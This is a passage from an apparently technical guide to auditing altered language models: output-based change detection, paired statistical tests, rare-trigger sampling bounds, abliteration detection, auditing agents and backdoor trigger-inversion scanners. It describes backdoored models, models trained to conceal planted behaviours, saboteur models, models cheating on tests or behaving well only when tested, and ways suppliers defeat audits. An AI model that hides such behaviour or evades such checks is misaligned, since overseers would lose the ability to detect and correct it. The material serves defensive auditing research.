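Gao and colleagues tested each model by giving it the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages and sampling an average of ten 50-token continuations per passage. The test's median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4 per cent. It also had more than 50 per cent power against a model fine-tuned on computer code for 42 steps, although the test passages had nothing to do with code. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024.

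The statistic can be zero for models that behave differently, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers a question with "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" half the time, and another answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Each word appears at its position half the time in both models, so the test can't distinguish them.

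Cai, Shi and colleagues (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025) later found that the test was weak at detecting small changes. Its statistical power was below 0.2 against quantized copies of smaller models. They also found that a difference in serving software alone could produce a false result.

### Comparing probabilities

An answer shows which token the program drew, but not how probable it was. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a much more sensitive test from these values. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities. After repeating this N times for each model, they average the values for each token and compute

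S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two models' averages for token i and n is the number of tokens.

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly mix the measurements from both models, split them at random into two groups and recompute S. The p-value is the share of splits that give an S at least as large as the original. Suppose three measurements of one token give −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2 for one model and −2.0, −2.1 and −2.2 for the other. Six numbers can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference as large as 1.0, so p = 2/20 = 0.1. With ten measurements per model there are 184,756 splits, and p can be as low as about 0.00001.

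To measure sensitivity, the same researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They applied it to five open models, which gave 290 altered copies. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5.

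Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It was much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added matrices instead of the original weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps changed them about as much as one ordinary step.

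Only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In 2026 some of the same researchers published a test that doesn't need them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the scores of the two tokens differ by g, the program picks the higher-scoring one with probability

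1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

When two tokens are tied, each comes up half the time. Suppose a small change to the weights raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025, and confirming that would take hundreds of thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 0.99995, so a few samples are enough.

Ties like this are common in practice because computers store scores with limited precision and server noise can put either of two close scores ahead. To find them, the researchers send short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. They sample each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. For each later check, they sample five of the prompts three times each. The test had an AUC of about 0.9 on TinyChange and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as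 the next-best test that uses only text.

Monitoring 53 commercial services for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model.

### Allowing for honest differences in serving

Honest providers choose their own temperatures, numerical precision and system prompts, and some penalize repeated words. All of these choices change the outputs. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single reference distribution in H₀ with a set of distributions, one for each legitimate way to serve the model. Its test checks whether a provider secretly answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. The test requires the weights of the model the provider claims to serve, but only text from the provider.

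The reviewer runs the claimed model on each returned answer and calculates how improbable the model finds each token. The surprisal of a token is −log of its probability. The score of an answer is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation,

where the expected value and standard deviation are those for text that the claimed model writes itself. If a typical answer has a total surprisal of 40 with a standard deviation of 5.5, an answer with a total of 62 has a score of 4.

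Honest settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers with very high scores. The test therefore uses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the common shift, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, found the count that only 5 per cent of audits exceeded in each, and used the highest.

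They tested 26 services that appeared to serve one of two open models honestly. With 200 requests per audit, the false positive rate was at most 6.9 per cent on any of them. For each of several substitute models, they also measured the power of the test when 10 per cent of the answers came from the substitute. The results for Qwen3.8-27B as the claimed model were:

| Substitute | Power on answers of up to 30 tokens | Power on answers of up to 400 tokens |
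|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Previous release, from the developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Across both claimed models, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 cases. It was lowest for long answers from the developer's own copy of the previous release, where it never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated on the same set of honest configurations, detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions that Mei and colleagues tried it on.

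The result depends on which configurations the reviewer counts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out configurations that penalize repetition, the false positive rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9 per cent. A service that openly added its own standing instructions failed 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones.

### Too sensitive or too tolerant

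Like a hash, a very sensitive output test can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. One step of training on a harmless conversation can trigger the same alarm as a planted behaviour. If a supplier says that it has fine-tuned the model, the reviewer learns nothing new from an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to find 37 suspected changes in 189 services, and asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

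Tests that look only at a model's answers can't show why the answers changed. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify models by the simple choices they tend to make, such as which number they pick when asked for a random one. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. The same model can fail the audit when only its settings have changed. Miao and colleagues state that a failed audit can't show whether the provider changed the model, added a search tool or altered something else.

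Unlike a hash, these tests can miss a change altogether. Ordinary fine-tuning shifts the model's probabilities on almost every prompt, so even the prompt "x" reveals it. But a targeted edit can leave them barely changed on ordinary prompts, as Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 did. Even the most sensitive output test can't detect an edit that has no effect on the test prompts.

Tolerance makes rare behaviour even harder to detect. In Mei and colleagues' audits of 200 answers, the test raised an alarm only when at least six to nine answers, or 3 to 4.5 per cent, were atypical. This threshold works for substitution because the provider picks requests at random, so if it substitutes 10 per cent of answers, about 20 in a batch of 200 will be substituted. But a backdoor responds only to its trigger, which may not appear in any of the 200 prompts.

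A dishonest provider can also recognize the test prompts and, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, tune a new model to give the old model's answers to them.

### How many prompts it takes to include a trigger

Suppose a share p of prompts contains the trigger and the reviewer draws n prompts at random. Each one lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one contains it is

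1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95 per cent, (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Prompts needed for a 95 per cent chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

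Even a large safety evaluation can miss a rare trigger. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) notes that OpenAI checked its o1 model for deception on about 100,000 prompts. A sample of that size has a 9.5 per cent chance of including a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts.

An attacker can make p much smaller than that. If a reviewer starts each prompt with two words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, a particular pair such as "Quartz ledger" comes up once in 100 million prompts on average, so the reviewer needs about 300 million prompts. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) uses the same formula for a search through possible triggers, where p is the share of candidates that activate the backdoor. That share is larger if inexact versions of the trigger also work.

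A prompt that includes the trigger reveals the change only if the payload then appears and the reviewer notices it. If the payload appears on half of triggered prompts, the reviewer needs twice as many prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows how often a few runs miss a behaviour that a prompt can produce. After five runs per prompt, 771 prompts had produced an unsafe answer from a Qwen model. After 150 runs, 1,554 had, although the overall share of unsafe answers had barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent. Repeated runs show which prompts can produce failures, but a reviewer who has a fixed number of runs and wants to see at least one failure does at least as well by using a new random prompt each time.

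### What a clean result establishes

If n random prompts produce no sign of a behaviour, the reviewer can put an upper limit on how often it occurs. A behaviour with rate r stays hidden in all n runs with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent limit

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a behaviour never appears in a set of test runs, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Bulut uses to report error rates, gives an upper limit on how often it occurs. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 1.5 per cent after 200 runs and 0.15 per cent after 2,000. After three million runs it is one in a million, which would still allow ten occurrences a day in a service that handles ten million prompts a day.

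The limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. A reviewer who samples from last month's customer questions learns how often the behaviour would appear in similar questions. An attacker who knows the trigger doesn't draw prompts at random and can produce the payload whenever they like.

A reviewer who has both checkpoints can sometimes measure a rare behaviour with far fewer runs. Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that fine-tuning has made rare. They compare the two models' probabilities for each next token and exaggerate the difference to make the failure more common. Suppose a bad token has probability 0.01 in the original model and 0.001 after fine-tuning. Reversing that change and then going the same step beyond the original model raises the probability to about 0.09. They count failures in the exaggerated model and use the token probabilities to calculate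 the rate in the fine-tuned model.

In one test, the models had to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs of each model typically produced no failures, and measuring the failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs. With about 1,000 labelled runs, Reichherzer and colleagues could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. However, they have to specify the failure in advance and choose prompts on which it can occur. For a backdoor, they need to know the payload already and have a prompt that contains the trigger.

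## Auditing the behaviour of the changed model

Once an output test indicates that the model's behaviour has changed, the reviewer has to find out how. The first step is to give both models the same prompts and read the answers that differ.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose the reviewer sends 1,000 prompts to both models and labels every answer safe or unsafe. On 35 prompts a safe answer has become unsafe, and on 15 an unsafe answer has become safe:

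| | Suspect safe | Suspect unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted version safe | 865 | 35 |
| Trusted version unsafe | 15 | 85 |

The suspect gives 120 unsafe answers and the trusted version 100. To judge whether chance could explain such a difference, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 950 prompts on which the models agree. If the change had no overall effect on safety, each of the 50 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b disagreements in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

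(b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8.

By the usual approximation, a value of 8 or more would occur by chance about once in 200 times, so p is about 0.005. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the suspect is worse can follow Kübler and colleagues and calculate the exact chance of getting at least 35 heads in 50 tosses, which is 0.003.

A reviewer who compared only the totals, as if they came from two separate sets of prompts, would miss the change. The difference is 2 percentage points and its standard error would be 1.4 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Pairing is more sensitive because both models get the same prompts, so a sample that happens to be easy or hard affects both totals alike.

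A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model's behaviour has changed, even if the answer looks alarming. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how many answers change when the model has hardly changed. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three small chat models and gave them 562 harmful requests, along with the first few words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Between 3 and 10 per cent of the answers changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not shift significantly in any of the models. A reviewer who finds 30 newly unsafe answers should therefore count the newly safe ones before drawing a conclusion.

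The 4-bit copies did show real shifts, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2 per cent of the requests, up from 18.0. Only the copy answered harmfully on 68 requests, and only the original did on 33. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts (written to get round a model's safeguards), down from 45.0. Another common 4-bit format shifted neither model. The amount of compression therefore doesn't predict the effect, and even a conversion made in good faith needs its own comparison with the original.

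All these counts depend on who labels the answers. Reviewers usually leave the labelling to another language model. Kaya checked one such judge by hand, reading every pair of answers that it had labelled differently and a random sample of the pairs it had labelled the same. On Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1 per cent of the replies harmful, while Kaya's labels implied 38.3 per cent. Many of the disputed replies had begun to comply when they reached the 128-token limit. A reviewer with too many answers to read can sample them in the same way.

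### When the average scores are equal

McNemar's test detects a net shift, so it can't detect changes that cancel out, as when some correct answers become wrong and a similar number of wrong ones become correct. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues drew attention to such changes in compressed models and called them flips.

Models with the same accuracy often get different questions right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. Half of the 145 pairs disagreed on at least 7.2 per cent of the questions. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is 0 and p is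 1 for this test, although about a third of the results changed.

In a safety review, the total number of refusals could stay the same even though the changed model refuses more questions about medicine and fewer about explosives. The reviewer should group by topic the questions on which the two models disagree, and test each topic separately. With 20 topics and a significance threshold of 0.05, chance will produce about one false alarm, so each topic needs a stricter threshold.

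Nor does a high p-value prove that two models are equally safe, since a small test can miss a large difference. To claim equivalence, the reviewer has to choose in advance the largest difference m that would not matter, and then show that the true difference is smaller. If the models disagree on a share d of prompts, Singh gives the number of prompts needed as

n = d · ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)².

The two constants correspond to a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80 per cent chance of confirming it if the true difference is zero. With disagreement on 5 per cent of prompts, as in the example above, a margin of 2 percentage points requires 773 prompts and a margin of 1 point requires 3,092.

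### Describing what has changed

Reviewers who label answers as "safe" or "correct" find only the changes they thought to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding unexpected changes. Both models answer 1,000 real user prompts, and a language model describes how each pair of answers differs. A program groups similar descriptions, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives more dangerous advice". The method then tests each hypothesis on another 500 prompts, measuring how often the behaviour appears and checking whether it comes from the model the hypothesis names.

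The method worked on a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. It detected that the model gave unethical or dangerous advice. Such advice appeared on only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts, but each time it was the fine-tuned model that gave it. The method also detected that the average answer had shortened from 496 tokens to 68.

The method failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought out this assumption, and the model never stated it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that nobody has tested such methods thoroughly enough to rely on them alone for an audit.

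### Harmful changes that need no trigger

Some harmful changes are easy to find because they affect almost every relevant prompt. The most common of these is the removal of refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour.

A short test can detect a large drop in refusals. Suppose the trusted version refuses all of 20 harmful requests and the suspect version answers 10 of them. The two versions then disagree on 10 requests, and in every case the suspect is the one that answers. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 10 going the same way would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

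People can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly, which is called abliteration. When a chat model processes a harmful request, its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) shift in a characteristic direction. Abliteration changes the weights so that the layers no longer add anything in that direction. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, asks whether a platform that hosts models could detect such edits from the checkpoint's internals. The audit needs the trusted version of the model and combines two signals.

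One signal is the refusal gap, which measures how much further harmful prompts move the activations in the refusal direction than harmless prompts do. The audit computes the ratio

ρ = gap in the suspect / gap in the trusted version,

which is close to 1 in an intact model and falls towards 0 as refusals disappear.

The other signal measures how much of the weight difference ΔW lies in a single direction:

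E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of ΔW, which give the sizes of its independent components from largest to smallest. If they are 3, 1 and 1, then E₁ = 9/11, or about 0.82. E₁ is 1 for an edit confined to one direction and close to 0 for a change spread evenly over many directions. The audit puts −ρ and E₁ on a common scale and adds them.

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public checkpoints without working refusals and 37 benign ones (26 fine-tunes, 9 merged models and 2 instruction-tuned models). The combined score had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the refusal gap and 0.90 for E₁ alone. It detected 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 (3 fine-tunes and 2 merged models). With the threshold set on other model families, it detected 90 per cent of the checkpoints without working refusals and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the benign ones.

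The signals make up for each other's weaknesses. The refusal gap can miss the edits some tools make to remove refusals along several directions at once, but E₁ detects them. But E₁ also reacts to harmless edits. It was still 1.0 after someone retrained an abliterated model to refuse again. The benign set contained no models with strengthened refusals, so the false positive rate could be higher in practice.

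Hurtado also found two ways to defeat the audit. An uploader can name an already abliterated model as the trusted version, so that the suspect model looks unchanged by comparison. This worked in both cases Hurtado tried. An owner can also train the model to pass the audit. After 600 steps of this training, a small Qwen model passed on both signals while giving unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts in a separate test.

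The audit missed that model, but sending it the 20 prompts would have exposed it. Hurtado's labels also came from a behavioural test, in which another language model judged each checkpoint's answers to harmful prompts. The study therefore can't show that the internal signals detect removed refusals that such a test would miss. For a reviewer who can run the suspect model, asking it harmful questions is simpler and, at least in this case, harder to evade.

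### Auditing agents

Some fine-tuned models behave well until they receive a request in a particular form, such as a secret code, so asking harmful questions directly doesn't always reveal the change. A fixed list of questions won't contain that form, so an auditor has to find it. An auditing agent is a language model that does this kind of investigation, using tools and choosing each step based on earlier results.

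Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built one for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, gets the customer's training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. It can

- read single training examples,
- get a summary of the whole dataset,
- send the same prompt to both models,
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests,
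- run the benchmark again after altering the requests, and
- write and run Python code.

One audit shows how the tools work together. The training data contained conversations in a cipher. The agent read three of them, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both models a dangerous question. The original model replied that it couldn't read the message. The fine-tuned model answered in the same cipher with harmful instructions, which the agent decoded.

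The agent decides when it has enough evidence, then gives the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons. A score of 3 or 4 means small inconsistencies, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failures. The company chooses the score at which it flags a model. An audit that used only the training data and queries took about 24 turns and cost around $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tune.

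Egler and colleagues tested eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, and had an agent audit each one 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged harmful fine-tunes in 56.2 per cent of their audits, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It flagged each of the eight at least once.

The 1 per cent figure is uncertain because it represents one audit out of 100, and those 100 audits covered only five models. With a threshold strict enough that no audit of a benign model is flagged, the detection rate falls to 6.2 per cent. Some of the high scores for benign models reflected real problems in their behaviour. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests.

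Repeating the audit improves detection. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits using only the training data and queries to the model, then had another agent read the results and investigate further. The detection rate was 49.4 per cent with no false positives, compared with 5.6 per cent for single audits with the same tools.

Someone who has downloaded a suspect checkpoint rarely has its training data, and the results are much worse without it:

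| What the agent could use | Audits of harmful fine-tunes flagged at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 1.4% |
| The fixed benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and queries | 20.3% |
| Training data, queries and the fixed benchmark | 35.6% |
| Training data, queries and the altered benchmark | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

An agent that gave random scores would flag 1 per cent, so queries alone were almost useless. Egler and colleagues did not test queries and the benchmark together without the training data, so their results do not show how much withholding the data would weaken an otherwise complete audit. But the data shows the agent which cipher or phrase to try, so a reviewer should ask the supplier for it, though a dishonest supplier can leave out the examples that matter.

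### Auditing without the training data

Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of them found it. Human auditors can be tested on a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, to investigate 56 models.

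Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the situation. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour by training either on example conversations or on documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour.

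The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess describes the planted behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the audited model, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful tools put the audited model in unusual situations. They had it continue plain text outside any conversation, write the user's next message instead of its own, or continue an answer that someone else had started. Giving the agent these options alone made no difference, but success rose to 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent respectively when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results.

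The agent rarely found the model's favouritism towards Anthropic staff by chatting, but with a tool that had the model write the user's messages, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent asked for feedback while posing as staff from different companies and saw that the model favoured Anthropic's.

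Sheshadri and colleagues traced the agent's failures to three causes. First, it often ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion, the agent never used it. Second, it followed false leads. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered model reported faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Third, the agent sometimes had the right evidence and drew no conclusion from it. For example, when the agent audited a model that cheats on programming tests, a tool that reads activations picked out features about programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

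The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on example conversations and then with the stronger method against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A supplier with something to hide could use similar training, so this may be the more realistic figure. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results can't be used to estimate a false positive rate.

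In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

### Whether clever probing beats random prompts

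An audit shows a model's behaviour only on the inputs someone tried, whereas the weights, as Bulut points out, determine it on all inputs. The usual reply is that a good auditor uses each answer to choose the next question rather than picking inputs at random.

An auditor can search for a backdoor's trigger step by step if the model's answers contain hints. Suppose the trigger is a pair of words from a list of 10,000. There are 100 million ordered pairs, and a random search would have to try a large share of them. If either word alone slightly changed the model's answers, the auditor could find the words one at a time in at most 20,000 tries. If the answers change only when both words are present, failed attempts give no hint about which pair to try next, and an auditor can do no better than a random search.

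Adaptive probing is a good way to follow up a clue, but a poor substitute for a broad set of test prompts. In the cipher audit the clue came from the training data, and in the favouritism case it came from the messages that the model wrote as the user. When Egler and colleagues allowed the agent only to query the two models, a fixed list of 330 harmful requests did far better than the questions the agent chose.

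The agent's investigation also gives no upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs, because the 3/n rule holds only for random prompts. To set one, a reviewer also needs to test the model on a random sample of prompts. Even then, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

If a hidden trigger gives no hints, auditors need other methods, such as scanners that search for the trigger or tools that read the model's weights and activations.

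### What an audit report has to record

An audit report should include the exact prompts, how the auditor chose them, and both models' answers to each, so that another reviewer can repeat the audit and see what it did not cover. Totals alone can hide changes in individual answers. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. The researchers making these claims never stated in advance how large a difference would matter, and never released the individual answers for the tests they relied on.

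The report should also give the program that ran the models, the temperature, the length limit, any standing instructions, and the rule or model that labelled the answers. The labelling rule can affect the results more than the change under review does. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same text raised a model's score on school maths problems from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. If an agent did the audit, the report should give the agent's name and version, its tools, the number of runs and the score from each, because one run can flag a model that another run passes.

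The auditor's access matters just as much, because a clean result from an agent that could only chat with the changed model is much weaker evidence than one from an agent that had also read the training data. The report should specify what access the auditor had and include the hashes of both checkpoints, so that nobody can later apply the result to a different file. Hurtado's records, for instance, list the exact revision of every checkpoint and the date of the scan.

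Finally, the report should list the behaviours that the audit did not test. If the audit covered only single-turn English conversations, a reader should not assume that the model is safe in other languages, in long conversations, or when it writes code and uses tools. The list should also include any condition that none of the prompts met. For the model that assumed its users were women, it would note that few prompts were likely to elicit a response that showed this assumption.

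## Searching for a hidden trigger by running the model

A reviewer who suspects that a model has a backdoor, but has no idea what triggers it, can use a program to search for the trigger. The program runs the model thousands of times, looking for an input that changes its behaviour far more than an ordinary input would. Researchers first built such programs for image classifiers, where the search is easiest to understand.

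### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and works back to an input that causes it. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, does this for every class that an image classifier can report. For each class t, it looks for a patch that makes the classifier answer t whatever the image shows. Let Δ be the patch's pattern and m a mask with values from 0 (pixel unchanged) to 1 (pixel fully covered). The patched image is

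x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The program adjusts m and Δ in small steps to minimise

loss(f(x′), t) + λ·Σm,

where f is the classifier, the loss is high when the classifier doesn't answer t, and λ sets the penalty for covering more of the image.

A large enough patch can make even a clean model predict any class. An unusually small patch for one class is the sign of a backdoor. Suppose the patches for seven classes cover 88, 94, 97, 100, 103, 107 and 15 pixels. The median is 97, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 8.9 pixels. The last class is 82 pixels below the median, or 9.2 of these units, and Neural Cleanse flags any class more than 2 units below.

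The search is slow because every class needs its own optimisation. A later program, K-Arm, spends most of its time on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid teams to build backdoor detectors.

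### Why text is harder to search

An optimiser can't adjust a word in small steps the way it can adjust a pixel's brightness. Piccolo, one of the TrojAI programs, therefore replaces the unknown word with a weighted mix of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights. The best mix may be 30 per cent one word and 20 per cent another, which can't be entered as text. Piccolo therefore checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of the heavily weighted words, and doesn't need to find a working trigger. On 3,839 text models, about half of them clean, it had an AUC of around 0.9.

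Piccolo's targets were mostly models that choose from a short list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative", but the payload in a chat model can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible payloads of 20 tokens, and the program has to search for the trigger and the payload together. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that the quantity being minimised in this joint search oscillates so badly that the search doesn't settle on an answer.

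A search for a trigger can also find words that the model is right to react to. For example, a search for an input that makes a model call a film review positive will soon find "magnificent". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore recommends excluding words that naturally favour the suspected payload.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose the payload is "Click this link for more information". The attacker plants it by training the model to write "this" after "Click", "link" after "Click this", and so on, whatever the user asked. The researchers proved, under certain assumptions about the training, that these connections remain strong without the trigger. So if someone starts the model's answer to an ordinary prompt with "Click", the model tends to write the rest of the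 payload.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token y₁. It puts y₁ at the start of the answers to n ordinary prompts x₁, …, xₙ and calculates the average probability of each possible next token y:

q(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ P(y | xᵢ, y₁).

BAIT then adds the token with the highest average probability across the prompts and repeats the calculation. Because a small sample of prompts gives imprecise averages, it follows several of the best tokens at each step. If y₁ is an ordinary word such as "The", the best continuation depends on the prompt, so no token has a high average. But if y₁ is "Click", "this" has a high average over prompts about cooking, tax and football. BAIT combines the probabilities into a score and flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

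BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Five inversion methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives nearly the same averages for 153 models and six types of attack.

These results apply to payloads with fixed wording. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, or agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests, the payload's wording varies, so BAIT has no fixed sequence to find.

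### What the TrojAI tests found

The US standards agency NIST ran TrojAI's tests in rounds, each with its own type of model. Teams practised on a public set of labelled models, then sent NIST their detectors as self-contained software packages. NIST ran the detectors without network access on models the teams had never seen, so the teams couldn't inspect the test models by hand or tune their detectors to them. Over the programme, the testers built 19,264 models, roughly half with backdoors. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

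The teams mainly used two approaches, trigger inversion and statistical analysis of the weights without running the model. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out among the other weights. Inversion may have worked better on large models because a trigger still has to change the output strongly, however many weights the model has. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. A team led by Purdue University scored AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text, and BAIT scored 1.00 in the round on language models.

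That perfect score comes from a test set of only 12 models. If six had backdoors and BAIT found them all, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Inversion results also depend heavily on implementation. In one image round, three teams' inversion methods scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Moving a method from images to text took substantial new work.

Whether the search succeeds also depends on how the attacker trained the model. A team at Indiana University studied why inversion works and found that the model's output often follows a characteristic pattern on inputs close to a planted trigger, which guides the search. The team then changed the training to remove this guidance, which defeated gradient-based inversion without weakening the backdoor.

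### Triggers that nobody planted

A shortcut that a model learns from its training data can work like a backdoor. If nearly all the cows in the data stand on grass, for example, a classifier may label any image containing grass as a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker can exploit them in the same way as planted triggers, and inversion finds both.

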